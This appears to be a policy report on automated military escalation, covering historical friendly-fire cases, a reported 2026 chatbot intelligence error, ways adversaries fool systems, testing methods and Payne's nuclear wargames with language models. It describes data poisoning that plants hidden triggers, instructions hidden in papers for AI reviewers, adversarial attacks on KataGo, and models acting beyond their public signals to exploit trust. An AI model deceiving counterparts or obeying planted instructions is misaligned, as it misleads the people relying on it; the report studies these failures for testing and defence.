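Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and firing. Aegis was not in its automatic mode, and Rogers himself decided to shoot. The ship sent ten radio warnings, seven of them on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. The other three used the civilian distress frequency but addressed an unidentified aircraft, and the pilots may not have realised they were the ones being called. Commander David Carlson, who commanded the frigate USS *Sides* nearby, later wrote that he had already judged the aircraft to be no threat, but his judgment did not reach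 Rogers in time to affect his decision.

Rogers had reason to think that waiting was dangerous. Fourteen months earlier, in the same waters, the captain of the frigate USS *Stark* had held fire as an Iraqi aircraft approached. Two missiles hit his ship and killed 37 sailors, and every American captain in the Gulf knew about it.

Whether automation would have stopped the *Vincennes* from shooting down the airliner would have depended on which facts the designers chose to count. The case is sometimes cited as an argument for automation, and an Aegis rule based on altitude and identification code might well have spared the airliner. An equally reasonable rule might not have, because the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was flying towards a ship in combat and had ignored ten warnings.

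The Iranian government did not believe that such an advanced ship could have shot down the airliner by mistake. It called the attack deliberate, and some Iranian leaders seem to have taken it as a sign that the United States was entering the war on Iraq's side. About two weeks after the shootdown, Iran accepted a ceasefire in its eight-year war with Iraq. Historians disagree about how much the shootdown contributed, since Iran was already losing ground. If it did contribute, the mistake worked as a powerful threat that the United States never meant to make. A stronger opponent that drew the same conclusion might have retaliated.

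### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

By 2003 software had a much larger role in identifying and firing at targets. The Patriot, an American ground-based system, finds objects by radar, classifies them and can fire at them automatically. During the invasion of Iraq it destroyed two friendly aircraft in eleven days.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board (New Lines Magazine, *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI*). The battery's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A British military inquiry found that the criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad, because they covered many models from around the world and not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado did not answer the battery's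 electronic request to identify itself, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery also lacked the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace. The battery's crew believed a missile was coming at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

The second was a US Navy Hornet on 2 April. According to flyingpenguin's *Hegseth Bans AI Safety, Three F-15E Shot Down by Friendly Fire*, a blog post sharply critical of the Pentagon, the system had classified the Hornet as an enemy rocket. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, saw the missile coming and tried to evade it, but it killed him.

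The blog dates the Army's switch from automatic to manual engagement to after the third death, but omits an earlier precaution. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), crews put their launchers on standby after the Tornado was lost, so that nothing could fire without a further order. When a false ballistic-missile track appeared on 2 April, headquarters told a battery to bring its launchers to "ready". The battery was still set to fire automatically, so its missiles launched as soon as the launchers were ready. By Scharre's account, headquarters had meant only to prepare to fire and misunderstood what its order would do.

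A less-discussed incident, in which nobody died, occurred between the two shootdowns. A Patriot's fire-control radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that destroyed the radar's dish. As at the reef, a radar beam led to a response in self-defence. In this case a human pilot decided to fire, both parties were on the same side, and the exchange ended after one response because the radar no longer worked. Even so, it is the closest of these incidents to the mutual misreading that strategists worry about.

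In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a study of the Patriot's performance. The board counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft in the first thirty days of the war, compared with nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. This is a large real-world instance of the false-alarm problem, because if the software had mistaken just one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. The board found that the aircraft-identification equipment performed poorly, that the batteries shared too little information with one another, and that operators had relied on largely automatic procedures designed for heavy missile attacks. It recommended giving operators more control.

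The Patriots also engaged all nine Iraqi missiles, apparently successfully. A crew that had switched off automatic fire and doubted every track would have been safer for allied pilots, but might have let a missile reach a crowded base.

Better technology has not ended such mistakes. In December 2024, as New Lines Magazine notes, a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni armed movement. Both aviators ejected safely.

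### The Chinese ship in spring 2026

The first three cases turned on sensors and on decisions that took minutes. The fourth began with a document.

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this case for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The military prepared to intercept the ship.

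The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, who had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like any other.

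All four of CNN's unnamed sources said that the military had made plans to intercept the ship, according to the CNN passage quoted in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). Only two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and only two said that military planes were in the air. Just before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that AI had helped to write it. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued on its commercial voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

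Many outlets carried the story, but they were repeating CNN, so their coverage doesn't make it more reliable. The military has neither confirmed nor denied it in public. Schuler writes that Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, while Raw Story reports that they declined to comment. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

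Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. Their letter also cited reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, Iran. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish that either failure occurred.

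The error is harder to explain because CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or the government's own. An official told CNN that a government chatbot would probably be a commercial model with access to government intelligence, as TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* reports. Most of the coverage calls the error a hallucination, meaning that the model made something up. The model may instead have read an ambiguous entry in the manifest too confidently, which would have produced the same report, since many industrial goods have both civilian and nuclear uses. Testing for a hallucination means checking whether the cited evidence exists, while testing for a misreading requires someone who knows what the goods are for.

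No one has said how long people had to stop the operation, but they probably had hours at least, because a cargo ship is slow and planning a boarding takes far longer than deciding whether to fire a Patriot. The analyst, the people who passed the report on and the commanders who acted on it could each have stopped the operation. TechSpot describes growing pressure on analysts to use AI to report faster, which may be one reason the analyst's check failed. Later readers saw a conclusion in an official format, with no sign of how the analyst had reached it. Their accepting it was probably not automation bias, since people who don't know that a machine produced a report can hardly be showing special trust in machines.

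A check at the end caught the error, but what prompted it is not public. If procedure requires officials to re-examine the intelligence before any boarding, the system had a working safeguard, though a late one. The military was lucky if the check took place only because one person happened to have doubts. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the services have no joint standard for catching AI mistakes when they identify and select targets.

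One source told CNN that the false report "almost started a war", but a similar mistake in 1993 led to no fighting. That summer, American intelligence, without any help from AI, wrongly concluded that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships and aircraft shadowed it for weeks, until a search in a Saudi port found none of the chemicals. China was humiliated and angry, and the United States refused to apologise. The peaceful outcome is only partly reassuring, because China agreed to the search in 1993, whereas in 2026 armed Americans would have boarded the ship in the false report during a war. The boarding could have turned violent if a sailor had resisted or a Chinese warship had been nearby.

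If CNN's sources are right, the case is good evidence that a chatbot's error can pass through several people and bring a military close to using force. There is no sign that China or anyone else planted false data to cause the error. No Chinese system was reacting to the American one, and the ship wasn't sending a signal that anyone could misread. Boarding the ship would have been a deliberate American act based on a false report, much like a military's response to an attack that never happened, and any escalation after that would have depended on people in Beijing.

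### Limits of the record

These four cases cannot give an overall error rate, because for three of them nobody outside the military knows how many similar situations passed without trouble. For the Patriot, two shootdowns in about 41,000 flights is a rate of roughly one in 20,000, but that figure covers one weapon in one month, against an enemy that hardly flew.

A 1980 Senate inquiry found that American officers had held 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 to evaluate warnings of a possible missile threat. None of the warnings came from an actual attack. A few of these false alarms became famous, including one in which a training exercise appeared on live screens as a Soviet attack. Most were routine, which is reassuring about the officers but also suggests that only a small share of false alarms ever becomes public.

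The cases that become public are an unrepresentative sample. A shootdown leaves wreckage, but people learn of a near-miss only if someone caught the error and someone later talked. Petrov's story did not come out until the Soviet Union had collapsed. If the boarding in 2026 had gone ahead and the sailors had found ordinary freight, the Pentagon might have blamed bad intelligence, and the chatbot's part might never have emerged. Successes also go unreported, such as when software correctly labels an airliner and a nervous crew holds fire.

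Secrecy also distorts the record. Three of the four cases are American, probably in large part because the United States has inquiries, leaks and a press that publishes them. China has been automating its forces for years, and there is no comparable public account of a Chinese error, but that is not good evidence that none has occurred.

Hindsight also makes the right choice look more obvious than it was, because it is easy to advise waiting and checking once we know which warnings were false. Petrov became a hero for doubting a warning, but the captain of the *Stark* lost 37 sailors after holding his fire.

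The biggest gap in this evidence is that none of the four cases involved enemy deception or exchanges between rival machines. Past cases can show that people sometimes catch a machine's mistake and sometimes make it worse, but almost all the evidence about either of those dangers has to come from experiments.

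## Testing whether a system can be fooled into the wrong response

A system that copes well with accidents may still fail against an enemy who has studied it. To check for this, testers first need to know what an enemy can do. Some tricks have worked in war for decades, while others have worked only in laboratories.

### How an enemy can mislead a system

Militaries have long used decoys in combat. On 9 June 1982, Israel flew drones over Lebanon's Bekaa Valley that looked like attacking aircraft on Syrian radar. Syrian missile crews turned on their radars and fired, which gave away their positions, and Israeli aircraft then destroyed most of the batteries. Software that identifies aircraft by speed and radar reflection could make the same mistake as the crews.

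Spoofing, which means feeding a sensor or data source a false signal that passes for a real one, is also common in the field. Ships broadcast their positions over a public radio system that does not check whether a broadcast is genuine. On the night of 18 June 2021, that system showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and a Dutch frigate sailing to within about two nautical miles of the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. Webcams showed both ships still in port in Odesa. Five days later, *Defender* did sail through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russia said its forces fired warning shots.

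Nobody has publicly established who faked the tracks. Bjorn Bergman, an analyst of ship-tracking data, found similar false tracks for nearly 100 warships. None of them appears to have led to a military response, presumably because navies have their own radars. A program that relied on the public feed would have recorded an intrusion that never happened.

Adversarial inputs are designed to make a machine-learning system give the wrong answer. Eckersley gives the example of a turtle whose markings led image-recognition software to label it a rifle. Such attacks are easiest for someone who can inspect the software, but they also work for someone who can only try inputs and see the answers. They are well documented in the laboratory, but there is no confirmed public case of one in combat. That may be because of secrecy, or because an inflatable tank is cheaper and also fools people.

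An enemy can also corrupt the data a system learns from. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents were enough to give a language model a hidden flaw, at every model size they tested. They chose a harmless flaw, in which a trigger phrase made the model produce gibberish. There is no public case of anyone corrupting a military system's training data in this way.

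An opponent may be able to corrupt a system's training data without breaking into anything, by behaving misleadingly when it knows the other side is recording. Egypt misled human analysts this way before it attacked Israel in 1973. It called up reservists for exercises so often that Israeli intelligence came to treat mobilisation as routine. A classifier trained on recordings of those months would probably have learned to classify mobilisation as routine too.

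A newer weakness is that language models may follow instructions hidden in a document as if their user had given them. People outside laboratories already exploit this. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give positive reviews. No military case is public, but a model that summarises captured documents or foreign social media will constantly process text that an opponent may have written.

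Fake images, video and audio are already common in wartime. GovConWire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts* (2026) describes fake videos of Iranian missiles hitting the aircraft carrier USS *Abraham Lincoln*, which US Central Command had to deny. Not every convincing fake needs AI. A clip that appeared to show an Israeli F-35 being shot down drew millions of views but came from a video game. All this material was aimed at the public, and nothing suggests that it changed what any military system did. Fakes can also make people doubt what is real. Researchers at University College Cork found that some people had begun to dismiss genuine footage of the war in Ukraine as fake.

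### False provocation and false calm

All these tricks can cause either a false provocation, in which the system registers a threat that isn't there, or a false calm, in which it misses a real one. An enemy planning a surprise attack wants false calm, as Egypt did. An enemy may want false provocation when responding will harm the defender, as it harmed the Syrian batteries.

Testers have to measure both false provocation and false calm, because it is easy to reduce one by increasing the other. A system that never responds can't be falsely provoked, but it would also miss every real attack. In peacetime, false provocation is the more obvious risk for unintended escalation. But false calm can contribute later, because a military that has failed to respond to an attack has good reason to loosen its rules for firing. When the captain of the *Vincennes* ordered his ship to fire on what turned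 out to be an Iranian airliner in 1988, he knew that the *Stark* had failed to defend itself against an Iraqi missile attack the year before.

The deceiver may also be a third party who wants two rivals to fight. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, revives the Cold War term "catalytic war", in which an outsider's action provokes a nuclear war between two other powers while the outsider stays unharmed, like a catalyst in a chemical reaction. Strategists at the time worried mainly that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately set the United States and the Soviet Union against each other.

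Johnson begins with a 2016 incident in which a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then said the report was fictitious. Johnson argues that AI will enable more groups to carry out this kind of manipulation, and even to attack early-warning systems. He also thinks leaders faced with too much information and unfamiliar technology will rely more on quick, intuitive judgments.

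This argument is about what could happen, and Johnson acknowledges that no catalytic nuclear war has ever occurred. The 2016 case led only to a tweet and involved no automated system. A third party would also find it difficult to fool a well-defended system without leaving traces that lead back to itself, although those traces help only if someone has time to follow them.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. Four different groups went through the same two-hour scenario. Participants favoured very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. They did not learn that rogue AI agents were responsible until the second half, set about a week later. The scenario did not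 include a third party trying to frame a state, and the findings come from notes on discussions, so they show what participants said they wanted, not what a government would do. Still, if the right response depends so heavily on who is to blame, a system that identifies a culprit within seconds and counterattacks automatically would be a good target for anyone trying to frame someone else.

Deception could also turn allies against each other. Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon whether it had assessed efforts to cause or exploit autonomous-weapon incidents to make the United States lose bases and overflight rights abroad (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, 2026). Incidents between allies can also happen without enemy deception, as when a Patriot system shot down a British Tornado.

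### Whether AI will clear the fog of war or thicken it

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may make battlefields harder to see, although many strategists expect better sensors and software to make them easier to see. His reason is that AI helps those who hide as well as those who seek. Suppose a country has 20 mobile nuclear launchers and an attacker's software can find every one. If the country adds 180 decoys that the software cannot tell apart from the launchers, the attacker has to destroy all 200 objects to be sure of hitting the 20 launchers. Geist thinks AI could generate such false pictures of the battlefield on a large scale, and calls the systems that would do it fog-of-war machines.

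Greater uncertainty about an opponent's forces could make crises more stable. A government that cannot be sure of destroying its rival's nuclear forces has less reason to strike first, and the rival has less reason to fear a first strike. But uncertainty also makes it harder to tell an exercise from an attack. It is unclear which effect would be larger, because Geist's argument is theoretical and nobody has tried the machines it describes in a crisis. The argument does give testers a reason to assume that opponents will get better at deceiving as they themselves get better at detecting.

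### The test, in order

The patrol aircraft from the reef, which jams a ship's fire-control radar after being tracked for five seconds, is a convenient example.

The testers start by writing down which response is unacceptable. "The system must not escalate" is too vague to test, but they can test "the system must not jam a ship that is only warning it off" because they script the ship's intention and therefore know the right response, which nobody does in a real crisis. They should write the rule before they see any results, or they will be tempted to explain failures away. They should also include actions other than gunfire and missiles, since a radar lock or a raised alert can provoke a rival too.

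Next, the testers work backwards from that response to the inputs that could cause it. A genuine warning, a receiver fault, another ship's radar or a faked signal could each cause the aircraft's software to register that a fire-control radar has been tracking the aircraft. They note who could influence each input.

Such a list is manageable for a system with a narrow job, but a language model accepts almost any text, so its list could go on indefinitely. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on this policy at the Pentagon, argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that language models would greatly increase the testing a weapon needs, while it is not yet clear what they would add.

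The third step is to run ordinary cases in realistic proportions. For the aircraft, these would include fishing boats, search radars, friendly warships and exercises. The Patriot crews of 2003 faced more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so a test made up mostly of missiles would have missed their main problem. The cases must also be realistic, unlike the slow simulated airliners that Bhutia and colleagues used. Some runs should contain real attacks, so that testers can also measure how often the system fails to recognise one.

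After that, a red team, a group that plays the enemy, tries to cause the unacceptable response. The testers should repeat this with the red team given different levels of access, from that of outsiders who can only watch the aircraft fly to that of people who have its software. Relying on the software staying secret would be unwise, because aircraft crash and opponents recover the wreckage. The testers should record how long the red team took and what it needed, since "two people managed it in a week with ordinary equipment" is more useful to a commander than "the system has a vulnerability".

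DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded work on both attacking AI systems and defending them. Its GARD programme, announced in 2019, developed defences against adversarial inputs and a shared platform for testing them. SABER, which began in 2025, is meant to build a red team that can attack AI-enabled air and ground systems under realistic battlefield conditions, using electronic warfare and cyberattacks as well as adversarial inputs. Evidence from such conditions has been missing, and it matters because a sticker that fools a classifier in good light may not work on a moving vehicle in the rain. Another programme, SemaFor, produced tools for detecting fake synthetic media. It ended in 2024, and DARPA says the tools have gone to government or commercial users, according to GovConWire.

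The fifth step is to run the tests again with sensors that are jammed, broken or missing. Two such problems probably combined in the loss of the Tornado, and either alone might have been survivable, so testers need to try combinations. Ten inputs that can each be working or degraded give 1,024 combinations, too many for live trials. Six well-chosen set-ups can cover every possible state of every pair of inputs, but they will not catch failures that need three things to go wrong at once.

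Testers then add the people who will operate the system. They insert false alarms and wrong recommendations into realistic shifts, and count how often operators catch these errors and how often operators reject correct advice. The shifts should be long and mostly uneventful, because someone who expects a trick every few minutes will be unusually alert.

In late 2025, NATO ran a similar experiment in which planners encountered deepfakes during realistic scenarios. GovConWire reports that even experienced planners were susceptible. That is plausible, but Reality Defender, which supplied the deepfakes, sells software for detecting them, and the account omits how many planners took part and how many were fooled.

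Finally, the testers repeat the work after each update. A change that fixes one weakness can open another, so they should rerun old attacks and give the red team time to look for new ones. This is expensive for software that changes often. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders the Pentagon to speed up its purchase of the newest AI models from several companies, so there will be more versions to test and less time for each.

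### What the Pentagon requires

The main American rule on such tests is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request operator input. Operators must be able to understand its displays and switch its functions on and off. Developers must test changes made after the first round of operational testing to confirm that critical safety features still work.

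The directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, so a developer cannot excuse a wrong engagement by saying the enemy tricked the weapon. It also states that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets", which reflects the trade-off between the risk of being fooled into attacking and the risk of being fooled into holding fire.

An earlier version required these measures to "ensure" that weapons worked properly. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, pointed out in a commentary on the new text that "provide sufficient confidence" is a softer requirement (Scharre, 2023). It is also more realistic, since no finite number of tests can ensure that a weapon will work properly. The bigger problem is that the directive does not define how much confidence is sufficient. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum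 thresholds of risk and reliability, but contains no figure.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before they enter service. A substantial change to the algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days and explain it, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory.

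The exemptions from senior review matter for machine-to-machine escalation. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or mass attacks by engaging equipment rather than people. Patriot and Aegis fit this description in their missile-defence role. Weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt, so a patrol aircraft whose only autonomous weapon was a jammer might never be reviewed by senior officials. Exempt weapons must still pass the ordinary tests.

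Other systems fall outside the directive altogether, including cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and any software that isn't a weapon system. It would therefore not cover two programs attacking each other's networks, and it does not cover Maven or the chatbot behind the false report about a Chinese ship in 2026.

These exclusions have reasonable grounds. Waiting for approval of every change to a missile defence system could leave a crew unprotected, and many programs that inform commanders have nothing to do with force. But the exclusions also mean that weapons militaries have hardly deployed get the strictest review, while systems already in use get the lightest.

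It is also hard to know how well the directive works. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that, as of 2019, no weapon was publicly known to have gone through the senior review. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it has applied the rules. It is unclear from these sources how rigorous the reviews have been, or whether more than a few have taken place.

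### The rules and the testing office since 2025

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The deadline was 3 September, and that week the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* still described the update as yet to be done. The Pentagon does not seem to have publicly announced a new version since, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to what it requires.

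The memorandum could both help and hurt testing. It calls for an AI test range, if Congress funds it, and for standard methods of testing AI for national security. The Pentagon and the director of national intelligence had 120 days to submit those methods for review, but the government may classify some or all of them. The memorandum also defines robustness to include performance "outside intended operating conditions", and an enemy would try to create such conditions. But it repeatedly orders agencies to adopt AI faster and remove barriers, and officials with deadlines can easily see a testing requirement as a barrier.

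Congress has considered tighter rules. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would write the directive's review process into law. It would also set criteria for testing, require systems to keep records of how they selected targets, and create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository might be the most valuable part, because the public record lacks near misses. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House version would extend the directive to mission planning, which might bring in some of the decision-support software that the directive now leaves out. Horowitz and Kahn criticise the Senate draft for regulating in too much detail. The Senate bill was still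 a draft in October.

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which would check the results, oversees weapons testing independently of the officials who buy the weapons. Under the directive, it approves test plans for major programmes and decides what further testing a changed system needs. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to about 45, arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere in the department. The armed services still run most of the tests, but they want the weapons, and the office exists partly to question their results. According to the Arms Control Association, the administration's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, while the Senate draft would give it more autonomous systems to assess.

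### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the patrol aircraft goes through a long series of tests and never jams the wrong ship. How confident should anyone be?

If the true chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually ask what value of p would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

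After n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, they need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

| Clean trials in a row | Failure rate they can rule out, at 95% confidence | Time needed at one live trial every ten minutes, day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Above 1 in 100 | Two days |
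| 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 | Three weeks |
| 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Seven months |
| 300,000 | Above 1 in 100,000 | Almost six years |

With one failure, the bound becomes about 4.7/n, so testers would need some 474,000 trials to support the same claim. If they fix the fault, they should strictly restart the count from zero, because the repaired system is a different system. They should also restart it after any other update that might affect the response.

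A weapon with the Patriot's 2003 failure rate of roughly one in 20,000 flights would have about a 13% chance of getting through 41,000 test flights without an error. Even a rate of one in 100,000 would mean a wrongly engaged aircraft about every ten weeks at the pace of flying in the 2003 war.

A computer simulating one trial a second would finish 300,000 in three and a half days, but the formula assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the testers write 1,000 scenarios and run 300 slight variations of each. If the variations of a scenario nearly always succeed or fail together, the testers effectively have about 1,000 trials, and can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 330. An error in the simulator, such as airliners that fly too slowly, affects every run, so more runs will not reveal it.

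### When an opponent chooses the inputs

Even 300,000 perfectly realistic and independent trials would provide little evidence about whether a system can be fooled. The failure rate calculated from them applies only when situations arise in the same proportions as in the test, and an opponent has no reason to keep to those proportions.

Suppose that only one input in ten million would make the aircraft jam the wrong ship. In 300,000 random trials, the testers would have about a 97% chance of never encountering it. They would then correctly report a failure rate below one in 100,000. That rate is an average over ordinary inputs. An attacker would look for the worst input within reach, and one who found this input could use it every time, making the failure rate 100%.

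Researchers have shown with the board game Go that a system can play far better than any human and still be fooled. The program KataGo had learned from tens of millions of games against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang and colleagues trained a second program only to find KataGo's weaknesses, and it won more than 97% of their games. Amateurs could beat this second program, but it led KataGo into a kind of position that KataGo misjudged and that ordinary games almost never produced. One of the researchers, a good amateur player, learned the method and used it to win without a computer's help. KataGo's developers then trained it on such positions, but a later study found that newly trained attackers could still beat it.

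A weapon differs from a Go program in ways that help the defender. The attacker in Go could play as many practice games as it liked, whereas a military can limit how often opponents see its systems react. A real opponent also has to carry out its deception physically, with ships and transmitters. But those limits are weaker if the opponent captures a system or buys a commercial product that uses the same model. Eckersley adds that identical systems share their weaknesses, so someone who can take over one drone may be able to take over all of them. Random failures are spread over years of mostly quiet patrols, but an opponent could choose to cause one during a crisis, when the other side is least likely to accept that it was a mistake.

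The zero-failure figure is still useful for accidents, which occur in roughly ordinary proportions. For deception, testers must rely on the red team's record of how much effort an attack took. That record gives only a lower limit on what is possible, since a more skilled or patient opponent may succeed where the red team gave up. Mathematical proofs can sometimes go further and guarantee that no small change to an image will alter its classification, but that guarantee does not cover decoys, which are not small changes to an image.

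Eckersley drew the stricter conclusion in 2018 that militaries should keep machine learning away from any input an adversary can influence until researchers understand these attacks and can defend against them. He recommended using it for logistics, repairs and defensive cybersecurity instead. His advice is hard to apply to warning systems, because they exist to watch the adversary, who can therefore influence nearly all of their input. Following it would have meant leaving machine learning out of targeting and most command systems, which the Pentagon has since chosen not to do.

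## Testing automated decision-makers against each other in simulation

An automated system can provoke wrong responses from a rival's system, as a red team tries to do, even when no one intends it. This can happen because each system's response changes what the other detects next. Tests of a single system usually miss these errors because the scripted opponent does not react.

Suppose the patrol aircraft from the reef jams a ship's fire-control radar for ten seconds whenever the radar has tracked it for five. The aircraft's software passes a test against a simulated hostile ship that switches its radar off when jammed. The frigate's software, which fires a warning shot if an aircraft jams the ship twice within a minute, passes a test built from recordings of aircraft that jam once and leave. When the two meet, the frigate's radar finds the aircraft again as soon as the jamming stops, and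 five seconds later the aircraft jams it a second time. The frigate fires a warning shot 20 seconds after its radar started tracking the aircraft.

A paired test could catch this because both systems face the same simulated crisis and respond to each other. Testers can measure how often one side relies on a false signal and whether it treats the other's accident as deliberate. They can also count the rounds before either side uses force, check whether the loop gain is above 1, and record whether either side de-escalates.

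Most of the public evidence comes from language models playing the leaders of invented countries, which are very different from the software on a frigate. But militaries now run language models on classified networks, and officers may soon ask them what a rival will do next.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

The most detailed public example is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, and the other had 347 warheads and 140 divisions.

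On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast what its rival would do. It then publicly signalled its intentions and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each option a score from −95 to 1,000, but the models were shown only the descriptions.

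Payne also built in accidents. They became possible once a side chose a nuclear-level action, the lowest of which was to announce that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The simulation then had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing the chosen action with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side that suffered the accident knew it was an accident.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
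|---|---|---|---|
| **Action matched the public signal** | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| **Forecast of the rival within 50 points** | 66% | 51% | 59% |
| **Reached the level labelled tactical nuclear use** | 12 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| **Reached all-out nuclear war** | Never | Once, by choice | Twice, by accident |
| **Wins without a deadline** | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| **Wins with a deadline** | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

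The counts out of 14 include both sides of each model's game against itself, while the wins leave those games out.

The choice of opponent seems to have mattered a lot. In a scenario about holding an alliance together, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond the first nuclear signal. Its game against Claude in the same scenario ended after 19 turns and escalated as far as a nuclear attack on a military base in the enemy's homeland. The game between Claude and Gemini lasted 16 turns and reached threats against cities. These are single games, so chance may explain part of the difference. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only against itself would have missed the escalation that occurred against Claude.

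### Signals that did not match actions

Overall, the models' actions matched their signals about 70% of the time. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but at middle levels, from nuclear demonstrations to limited nuclear use, it went further than it had signaled in 70% of its moves. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. Claude's opponents had the pattern in their record of past turns but did not adapt.

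The scoring probably exaggerates this change. Payne counted a match whenever the action came within 50 points of the signal. Large military exercises score 40 and a full-scale assault scores 80, so a side that announced exercises and then invaded would have counted as matching its signal. Most of the nuclear options are 75 to 150 points apart, so going one step beyond the signal usually counted as a mismatch. Some of Claude's gaps between signal and action were large however they are scored, though. In one game it signalled that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, and then threatened to destroy the enemy's major cities.

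Accidents can also look like deception in these figures. In one game, GPT-5.2 signalled several tactical nuclear strikes and chose the same action. An accident escalated the strikes to all-out nuclear war, and Payne lists the turn as a signal of 725 followed by an action of 1,000.

The timing of the signals limits what the games can show about misreading. According to Payne's description of the procedure, neither side saw the other's signal until the next turn, when it could also see what the other had done. Elsewhere he describes signals as a way to communicate within a turn, so the timing is not entirely clear. If the models did see the signals late, the games tested how a reputation for honesty affects a rival, but could not test whether a rival believes a false warning before it acts, which is what matters at the reef.

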